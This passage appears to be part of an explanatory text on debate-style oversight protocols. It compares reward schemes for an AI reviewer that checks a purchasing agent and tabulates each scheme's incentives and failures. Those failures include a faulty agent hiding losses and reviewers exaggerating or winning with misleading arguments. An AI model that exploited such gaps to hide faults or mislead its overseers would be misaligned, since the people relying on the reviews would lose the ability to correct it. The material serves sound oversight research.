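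The burden of proof therefore matters in a review. If the counter-advocate must prove a fault, the protocol will miss faults that only a delicate argument can establish. If the purchasing agent must prove that it is sound, the protocol will make needless corrections when only a delicate argument can establish its soundness. A count of many hidden orders is fairly stable because a few misread invoices hardly change it, whereas an argument about intent that rests on one ambiguous message is unstable.

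The protocol's guaranteed reward for an honest prover shrinks with each round. If a small error can grow fourfold at each of three levels, the guarantee is only 1/256. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round, so each round can include only a few. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build the protocol into language model training.

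### The rewards compared

The table applies each reward to the purchasing agent. The second column shows how much comparing the agent's reports with the suppliers' accounts is worth to the counter-advocate on average. The comparison saves the company 0.15 per review. A company can raise any of these values by paying more.

| Reward | Motive to search | Motive to exaggerate | What the company must observe | Main failure |
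|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each correction | 0.15 | Strong | The manager's decision | Favours tests that produce needless corrections |
| Brier score | 0.016 | None, but outside motives easily outweigh it | Whether the agent was faulty | Too little searching, and correction hides the outcome |
| 1 for a correct "above 0.20", 0.25 for a correct "below" | 0.038 | None, and it resists outside motives better | Whether the agent was faulty | Gives the manager no exact probability |
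| A full share in the company's results | 0.15 | None | Gains and losses from agents left running | A faulty agent may hide the losses |
| Agreement with a second reviewer | 0.045 | None if the reviewers' errors are independent | Both reviewers' reports | Shared mistakes can pay more than checking |
| Improvement in the manager's Brier score | 0.016 | Only to offset the manager's doubts | The manager's belief before and after, and the truth | Misleading arguments for true conclusions can pay |
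| Any movement in a predictor's estimate | 0.09 | Strong, unless the next turn exposes it | The estimates | False arguments may stay convincing |
| 1 for each confirmed mismatch | 0.15 | Depends on the penalty for false claims | An independent check of each claim | Rewards innocent mismatches too |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.2 on winning | 0.013, or 0.032 with a bar of 0.70 | Adds 0.125, or stretches reports to the bar | The decision and the truth | The manager must know what a win is worth |
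| 1 for a win that survives an audit, −0.22 for one that fails | 0.024 | Weak, but stronger if payment comes first | An audit of each corrected agent | A poor audit discourages honest cases |
| Separate investigator, advocate and forecaster | 0.15 for the investigator, at 1 per mismatch | Mainly the advocate's | Checks of claims, the decision and the truth | Exaggeration returns through the file or the speech |
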